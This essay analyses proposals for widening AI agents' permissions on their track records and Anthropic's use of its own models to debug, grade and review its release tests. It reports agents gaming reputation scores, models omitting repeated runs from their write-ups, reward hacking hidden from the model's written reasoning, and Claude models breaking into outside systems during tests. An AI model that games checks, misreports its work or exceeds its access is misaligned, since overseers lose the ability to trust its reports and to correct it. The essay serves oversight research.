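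Removing the author's name from a text is not enough to hide who wrote it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced models' preference for their own writing. When they removed more of the differences in style, the preference returned. They suggest that a model can recognise its own work by more than its wording.

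Assigning reviewers at random, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would stop an agent from choosing a lenient one but wouldn't make similar models' judgments independent. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none.

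Kohli estimates that a panel of people provides about twice as many independent votes as a panel of models, which partly supports using human spot checks. The comparison favours people somewhat, because human answers also defined what counted as correct. Anthropic's study of paid testers also showed that people do badly when they approve requests in bulk. In a spot check, a person instead examines a few cases properly. These checks should be unannounced, because some models graded honestly only when they thought someone was watching.

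An operator can also measure how much a second reviewer adds by testing both reviewers on requests that people have labeled as bad. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of 200 bad requests. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same request about twice. If both miss the same 13, the formula gives a correlation of (0.065 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.6, and the second reviewer has caught only seven of the 20 that the first missed. A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate when misses are this rare, so the operator should keep adding cases.

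## Proposals to widen an agent's permissions on its record

Reviewing every request is slow, whether a person or a model does it, so operators may want to review an agent less once it has done well. For example, an agent might start by drafting refunds for a person to approve and, after a few hundred good drafts, get permission to pay small refunds on its own. Guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, titled *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, calls a similar pattern "progressive autonomy". Its example is a coding tool with one mode in which a person reviews each action and another that gives trusted workflows full autonomy. It does not specify how a workflow becomes trusted.

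When an agent's permissions depend on its past performance, every record of that performance becomes evidence for granting them. A task log that engineers kept for finding bugs now affects what the agent may do, and they may not have protected it from tampering by the agent.

Three proposals from 2026 base an agent's permissions on different evidence. One uses the agent's reputation, another uses a log of its actions, and the third uses the text of the task instead of past performance.

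### Reputation in a market of agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) sets out a framework for AI agents that assign work to other agents and to people. In this framework, the *delegator* is the party that assigns a task, and an agent's *reputation* is its public, verifiable history. Each delegator decides privately how good that history must be for a particular task.

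An agent could receive standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo if its reputation score exceeds a threshold. Less trusted agents would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. Access to sensitive systems would still last for only one task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. If an agent's score dropped suddenly, the system would cancel its permissions immediately.

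After checking a finished task, the delegator signs a digital certificate that the agent completed it, and the certificate goes into a permanent record. The agent can't sign its own certificates, so this is a separation of duties.

The agent can still influence its record in several ways. In markets where quality is hard to judge, Tomašev and colleagues would treat a task as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period. A failure that nobody notices in time therefore counts as a success, although the system would lower the agent's score if someone found it later. One of their scoring methods also rewards clear, sound explanations, which the agent writes.

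Long chains of delegation also give agents a chance to distort the record. If agent A gives a task to B, and B passes part of it to C, A learns about C's work from a summary that B signs. B is responsible to A for the whole task, so it has a reason to describe C's work too favorably. The proposed remedy is to have a trusted third party certify B's monitoring of C.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also improve its score without falsifying any entries, by accepting only easy tasks. Suppose an agent fails 2 of 150 routine tasks and 8 of 50 difficult ones. Its overall success rate is 95%, but it would be about 99% if the agent took only routine tasks. The operator can prevent this by assigning the tasks or by keeping separate scores for different kinds of work. The framework allows for separate scores, since it includes certificates for specific skills.

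### A log written outside the model

In August 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published a different design, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, which attaches permissions to a *task template* instead of an agent's reputation. The template for a nightly accounting job might allow the agent to fetch a payment report, read two ledgers and post a summary to the finance team. Each run can lose permissions while it is under way but can't gain any.

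The log is written by the programs that issue credentials, check requests and control network traffic. Silverlock lets the agent's reports supplement this log but not replace it, because a prompt injection can influence both what the agent does and what it reports.

A process called the Grant Review Loop then compares the log with the template. It proposes removing a permission that went unused in many successful runs. It proposes granting a permission if its repeated denial coincides with failed work and both the task definition and the data's owner support access. A person responsible for the policy decides, and any change applies only to future runs.

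The agent can't edit this log, but it can affect its contents by choosing what to attempt. An agent that tries to open the customer database every night will produce 30 genuine denials in a month. Silverlock warns that repeated denials prove very little, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

Unused permissions are ambiguous too, because some are for rare emergencies. If a job needs a permission in 1% of runs, there is about a 40% chance (0.99⁹⁰) that 90 runs will pass without using it.

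A larger gap is that the log can show that the agent read both ledgers and posted a summary, but not that the summary was right. The review loop depends on knowing which runs succeeded, but Silverlock doesn't specify who judges that. If the agent judges its own runs, it can blame a failed one on a missing permission, and the log will contain a real denial to support the claim.

### Permissions computed from the task

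Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that determines an agent's permissions before each task. A small language model trained as a classifier predicts from the task description which of 15 permissions the task requires. The system grants a permission only if the agent's department may hold it, the classifier selects it, and no rule forbids it in combination with another permission.

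Noyan used 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments, keeping 100 of them for testing. Each of the 15 permissions counted for one to three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31.

| Permissions granted | Average risk points left | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31.0 | 0% |
| Everything the department may hold | 22.4 | 27.9% |
| Only what the department may hold and the classifier selects | 4.9 | 84.4% |

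The last figure overstates the benefit because removing permissions that a task needs also counts as an improvement. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 of the 100 tasks. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable classifier should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its precision at 0.90 or more, and no version met both conditions.

The method avoids the problem of a flattering record, but it makes the task description the main evidence for granting permissions. Noyan assumes that whatever assigns the tasks is trustworthy, and acknowledges that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". But an agent often writes the description itself when it gives part of its work to a helper.

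Suppose a user asks for a summary of last week's refund complaints. The main agent tells a helper to summarise the complaints, check them against the customer database and email the affected customers. The classifier may grant database access and outside email without misreading the instructions, which call for both. Through this indirect self-approval, the main agent obtains access that the user's request didn't justify, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't prevent it.

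The department's limit still applies, but it is loose. In the test, an agent that could word each description freely might have raised the average grant from 4.9 points to as much as 22.4. The rules against dangerous combinations help only a little. Applied to the full departmental limits, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk in three departments and none in the other three. They also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments where they reduced risk.

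A better safeguard would be to run the classifier on the user's original request and give no subagent more permissions than that request requires. Claude Code's auto mode similarly checks an agent's instruction to a subagent against what the user asked for.

| | Tomašev and colleagues | Silverlock | Noyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the evidence | Whoever assigned and checked the task | Software outside the model | Whoever writes the task description |
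| Who computes the score or proposal | A reputation system | The Grant Review Loop | A classifier |
| Who decides | The delegator, or an automatic threshold | A person responsible for the policy | Software |
| Where an agent could enter | Choosing easy tasks, explaining its work, reporting on other agents | Choosing what to attempt, perhaps reporting whether a run succeeded | Writing the description for itself or a helper |

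### What agents leave out of their own accounts

Two findings from October 2026 show why an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence, although relying on it would let an operator skip much of this process.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the models' methods with one that people had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

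The models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came largely from existing work. Owen and Bye note that the accounts "weren't directly untrue", so checking each sentence for falsehoods might not have exposed the problem.

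Both models were struggling with a single, very hard task, so the results can't show how often agents exaggerate in ordinary work. The researchers also couldn't tell how far the models meant to mislead. But they found the repeated runs because they had the transcripts, which a manager deciding on an agent's permissions may not read.

The other finding concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model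 didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase applies to their number. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have seen a modest improvement, while the total number grew by a quarter.

In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that the pressure caused the change.

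Withholding a permission doesn't retrain a model, so a promotion scheme wouldn't necessarily make agents less candid about their failures. The danger arises if the operator also uses the record to train agents or to choose between them. An agent that admits a failure then scores worse than one that leaves it out, and the operator may gradually replace candid agents with ones that don't report their failures.

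### Auditing the record

Suppose an operator widens an agent's permissions if it succeeds in at least 98% of 200 tasks. The agent fails 10 tasks but reports only 4 failures. Its real success rate is 95%, but its reported rate is 98%, so it gets the wider permissions.

The operator can have someone recheck 40 of the 200 tasks, chosen at random after the agent has filed its report. The audit leaves out 160 tasks, so the chance that it misses the first hidden failure is 160/200. If it does, 159 of the other 199 tasks are also outside the audit, so the chance of missing the second is 159/199. The chance of missing all six is:

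(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) × (156/196) × (155/195) ≈ 0.26

The audit therefore has about a 74% chance of finding at least one. Checking more tasks raises that chance, but each additional task raises it by less than the one before.

| Tasks audited, of 200 | Chance of finding a hidden failure | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 40 | 74% | 1.2 |
| 60 | 89% | 1.8 |
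| 80 | 96% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.0 |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every failure in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 70% of them, the chance of finding a failure with 40 checks falls to about 60%. Careful checks of 40 tasks could therefore be more useful than hurried checks of 60.

The operator also has to decide how to respond when the audit finds a hidden failure. If it only corrects the score, hiding more failures is safer for an agent than hiding a few. One discovery is enough to stop this agent, because 5 known failures in 200 give a rate of 97.5%. An agent that reported none of its 10 failures would pass about 97% of the time, because the audit would have to find at least five of them to bring its score below 98%.

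An operator would do better to treat any unreported failure as a reason to distrust the whole record, and to delay the promotion until someone has checked much more of it. The delay needn't be a punishment, since the agent may not have noticed its mistake. Penalising unreported failures more heavily than reported ones also gives agents less reason to stay silent.

### The case for using a record

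Fixed permissions are often a poor alternative. Silverlock observes that the people who set them may grant too much to avoid support requests. Noyan's departmental limits left more than two-thirds of the measured risk in place. If permissions are too narrow, work stops and users look for ways around them, as they did by approving every Python program in advance.

A complete and honest record is also much better than a guess. Under the 98% rule, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass about 95% of the time, while one with a true rate of 95% would pass only about 3% of the time. These figures assume that the tasks are similar, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the agent gets a single attempt. With five attempts, the weaker agent would have about a one in eight chance of passing at least once.

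An agent's record best supports widening its permissions when someone else assigns the tasks and judges the results, and when the new permission covers the same kind of work. Two hundred good refund drafts are reasonable evidence that an agent can pay small refunds, but little evidence of whether it should manage the payment system.

A record can justify removing a permission more easily than granting one. Restricting a good agent by mistake usually just delays work. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that a delegator could report false failures to damage a competitor's agent, so the operator should still check the complaints before making a restriction permanent.

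An agent's record is least useful for judging the risk of rare disasters. An agent that destroys important data once in every 1,000 tasks has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of completing 200 tasks without doing so. An audit of all 200 tasks would confirm that perfect record. For actions that nobody can undo, the operator needs limits that stay in place however well the agent has performed.

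## Anthropic's release decisions when the model helps to run the tests

An AI company grants a new model permissions when it lets its own staff use the model, and grants broader ones when it releases the model to the public. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped fix the tests that the company used in deciding whether to release the model.

### How Anthropic decides

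Anthropic bases its release decisions on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework. The policy sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on Opus 4.6, describes the steps. Three specialist teams tested the model and summarised their findings in a report, and a separate internal team wrote a critique of it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive received both documents and decided which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results.

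Different people therefore did the testing, gave the criticism and made the release decision. But they all worked for a company that wanted to sell the model, so they lacked the conflicting motives that the 1987 workshop on record-keeping recommended.

One threshold was the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 scored too high on the company's benchmark tasks to rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions, including a survey in which none of 16 people thought the model could do the job. This is weak evidence even of staff opinion, because if the 16 were a random sample, up to about 17% of all staff could have disagreed (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which also cited a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

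The survey did have one advantage over the benchmarks, because the model had no hand in scoring it.

### The model that debugged its own tests

To test a model, a company needs software that sets up each task, runs the model, records what it does and scores the result. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 "extensively", through Claude Code, to debug this software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a model with harmful goals could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that hurried teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

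This was possible because Opus 4.6 already had permission to work inside the company. That first grant gave the model a way to influence the evidence for the second grant.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the danger was small. It believed its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence may have passed through software the model had repaired. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* adds a better argument, that Opus 4.6 was too unreliable on complex tasks to undermine the assessment of its own behaviour, but this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. METR (2026) read the unredacted report and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly.

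A model can affect the result without having harmful goals. Suppose Anthropic can rule out a dangerous ability if the model passes fewer than 50 of 100 tasks. The model passes 46 and fails 42, and the other 12 crash because of a bug.

| What the debugger does about the 12 crashes | Score | Ability ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 46 of 100 (46%) | Yes |
| Leaves them out | 46 of 88 (52%) | No |
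| Fixes the bug and reruns them, and the model passes 8 | 54 of 100 (54%) | No |

Any of these could look like routine maintenance to a hurried colleague. Honest debugging will often make release harder, since a crash usually counts as a failure and fixing it raises the score. The worry is that someone will leave a bug in place because the low score looks right, much as nobody at JPMorgan checked the formula that halved the unit's reported risk.

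As a precaution, Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training and used the highest scores that any of them achieved. This protects against a single version scoring low, whether by chance or on purpose, but not against a fault in the scoring code used for all of them.

### What Claude models have done since

Anthropic has continued to use its models to assess its models. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online reference page, Opus 4.6 was one of the judges of mathematical proofs in tests of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, and also graded and reviewed transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two more uses in the company's August 2026 risk report.

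| What a Claude model did | Where this enters the chain from action to grant | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 debugged the software that tested it | Recording what the model did | Every change to the code |
| Opus 4.6 analysed its own test results | Condensing the record | The original results |
| Opus 4.6 graded work by Mythos Preview | Scoring | A random sample of the grades |
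| Sonnet 5 searched contractors' messages for misuse | Choosing what people read | Messages that it did not flag |
| Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the risk report | Commenting on the final account | The internal records behind its comments |

Anthropic needed the search because it had left its filters against biological weapons off for contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 went through every message they had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

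People can find false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but they can't find the misuse that Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would help only a little. If people read 3,000 of them and found no misuse, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 133,000 exchanges.

Anthropic gave one instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. After 24 minutes, it called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but criticised part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping tests out of the training data had repeatedly failed, and that Anthropic had removed all details of an important incident. Anthropic agreed the criticisms were fair and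 published them with the report.

The review counts in Anthropic's favour because the comments made the company and its models look worse. But Mythos 5 acknowledged at the start that it was one of the models under assessment, so its review isn't independent evidence. A reviewer trying to protect itself could also make some true criticisms and leave out a more serious one.

### Internal use and changing thresholds

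The August report also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but has not gone through the full set of tests that precede a release. Because Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, the review before internal use matters more than any release decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that review.

Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of capabilities. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The second test is more relevant to deciding whether to let the model do research inside the company.

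Anthropic had also rewritten two thresholds since its February report. The one for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but judges that they don't meet the new threshold. As at JPMorgan, changing the standard can bring something within the limit without making it safer, though there may be good reasons for the narrower wording. Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because the point of a commitment is to settle the response in advance.

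### What METR could see and publish

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed several of these documents on very different terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. On November 5, METR published its other two reviews, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

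| Subject of the review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (August report) | The internal report only | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Automated research (August report) | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| Speed of Anthropic's progress | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

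The Mythos 5 instance therefore had much wider access for the misalignment section than METR did. Jurkovic and colleagues expect better terms in future.

The November reviews concerned a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company's models meet it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

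METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this statement on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models.

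The August understatement was a mistake in a report that Anthropic's own staff were responsible for, and it isn't evidence that a model influenced anything. The private version contained the more cautious wording, so the company already had the information, and the problem arose when it decided what to tell the public. Better protection for the test software would not have prevented the mistake.

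METR's best guess was that, on tasks with clearly specified goals, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so it was free of one pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced. But Anthropic still controlled access, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely examine the company's systems or unreleased models.

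Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. That is believable, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

METR's assessment also wasn't designed to find out whether a model had altered its own tests. Its main estimate used scores from Anthropic's capability index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR also received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, so even the outside check relied partly on the company's AI.

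### OpenAI's review at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review comes at the right time, because employees might otherwise give the new model access to the software that will test it for release. But that review protects the release decision only if employees also keep the model away from that software afterwards.

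The people who judge the evidence are mostly inside the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's staff presumably also supply most of the evidence, since they run the models and the monitoring. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any major reinforcement-learning run continues. Such a document can make an argument easier to criticise, but the developer still chooses what goes into it.

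Some evidence now comes from outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. The trial's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. For a release decision, the assessors' independence will depend on whether they can run their own tests or have to rely on OpenAI's results.

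### The argument over using models as testers

Companies have a strong case for using models to help run tests. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on one set of 500 programming problems 25 times. Checking all 12,500 attempts for signs of cheating, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 2,080 hours, or a year of full-time work, and this was one benchmark among dozens. A model can also find bugs that tired engineers would miss. Under a tight deadline, refusing its help might leave more mistakes in the tests.

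Nobody seems to have published a case of a model deliberately biasing the tests for its own release. The closest evidence includes the Claude judges that mislabelled transcripts when told how their answers would affect training, and the models that left repeated runs out of their research reports. Mowshowitz also describes accidental damage to OpenAI's training process during the company's 2026 incidents, and he thinks the damage affected its safety research too.

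The absence of a known case is reassuring only if somebody would probably have noticed one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has biased its results. If a review that would catch the bias 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If the reviewers rely on the same model and would catch the bias only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 3.6%.

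Anthropic's recent record suggests that it can overlook serious problems in its tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic discovered this in July 2026, when it reread transcripts it already had after a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree most about what a model could do without anyone noticing. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and accepts that much of its wider argument fails if this is wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model good at hiding its abilities might recognise a test and hide them.

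Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credits Anthropic with disclosing the self-debugging but argues that transparency can't replace oversight. He wants independent evaluators with real authority. They would help with both the company's conflict of interest and the model's influence, but they would have the same 12,500 transcripts to review.

### How to find out

The easiest test would be for Anthropic to rescore the saved output from Opus 4.6's main safety tests, using code that no Claude model had touched. Since the answers would be identical, any difference in the scores would have to come from the scoring, and someone could trace it to particular lines of code. Some differences would exist because Opus 4.6 had rightly fixed bugs, so a person would need to review them before drawing conclusions.

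Faults in the test environment may have changed the answers themselves, and finding those faults requires running the tests again, which is noisier. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the gap between two runs could vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to about 7 percentage points, so the 46% and 54% in the earlier example might not reflect a real difference. Fifteen attempts at each task would bring the standard deviation below 2 points. External testers such as the UK AI Security Institute already run some tests of their own, and their results offer a partial comparison where they measure the same abilities.

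Neither method shows whether a model favours itself when it debugs. To test that, engineers could plant 20 faults in a copy of the software, ten that lower the model's score for a dangerous ability and ten that raise it. Repairing only the faults that raise the score would make the model look less dangerous and so favour its release. If the model repaired nine of those faults and three of the ones that lower the score, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The engineers should give the same faults to another company's model, in case one kind is harder to spot.

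A model might recognise that the faults were planted to test its honesty, and behave well only for that reason. Error-free test code also can't reveal whether a model is deliberately giving poor answers. But these experiments would at least address the more ordinary danger that a helpful model and a hurried team have made a mistake in the model's favour.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk reports. It had not done so for the August report.
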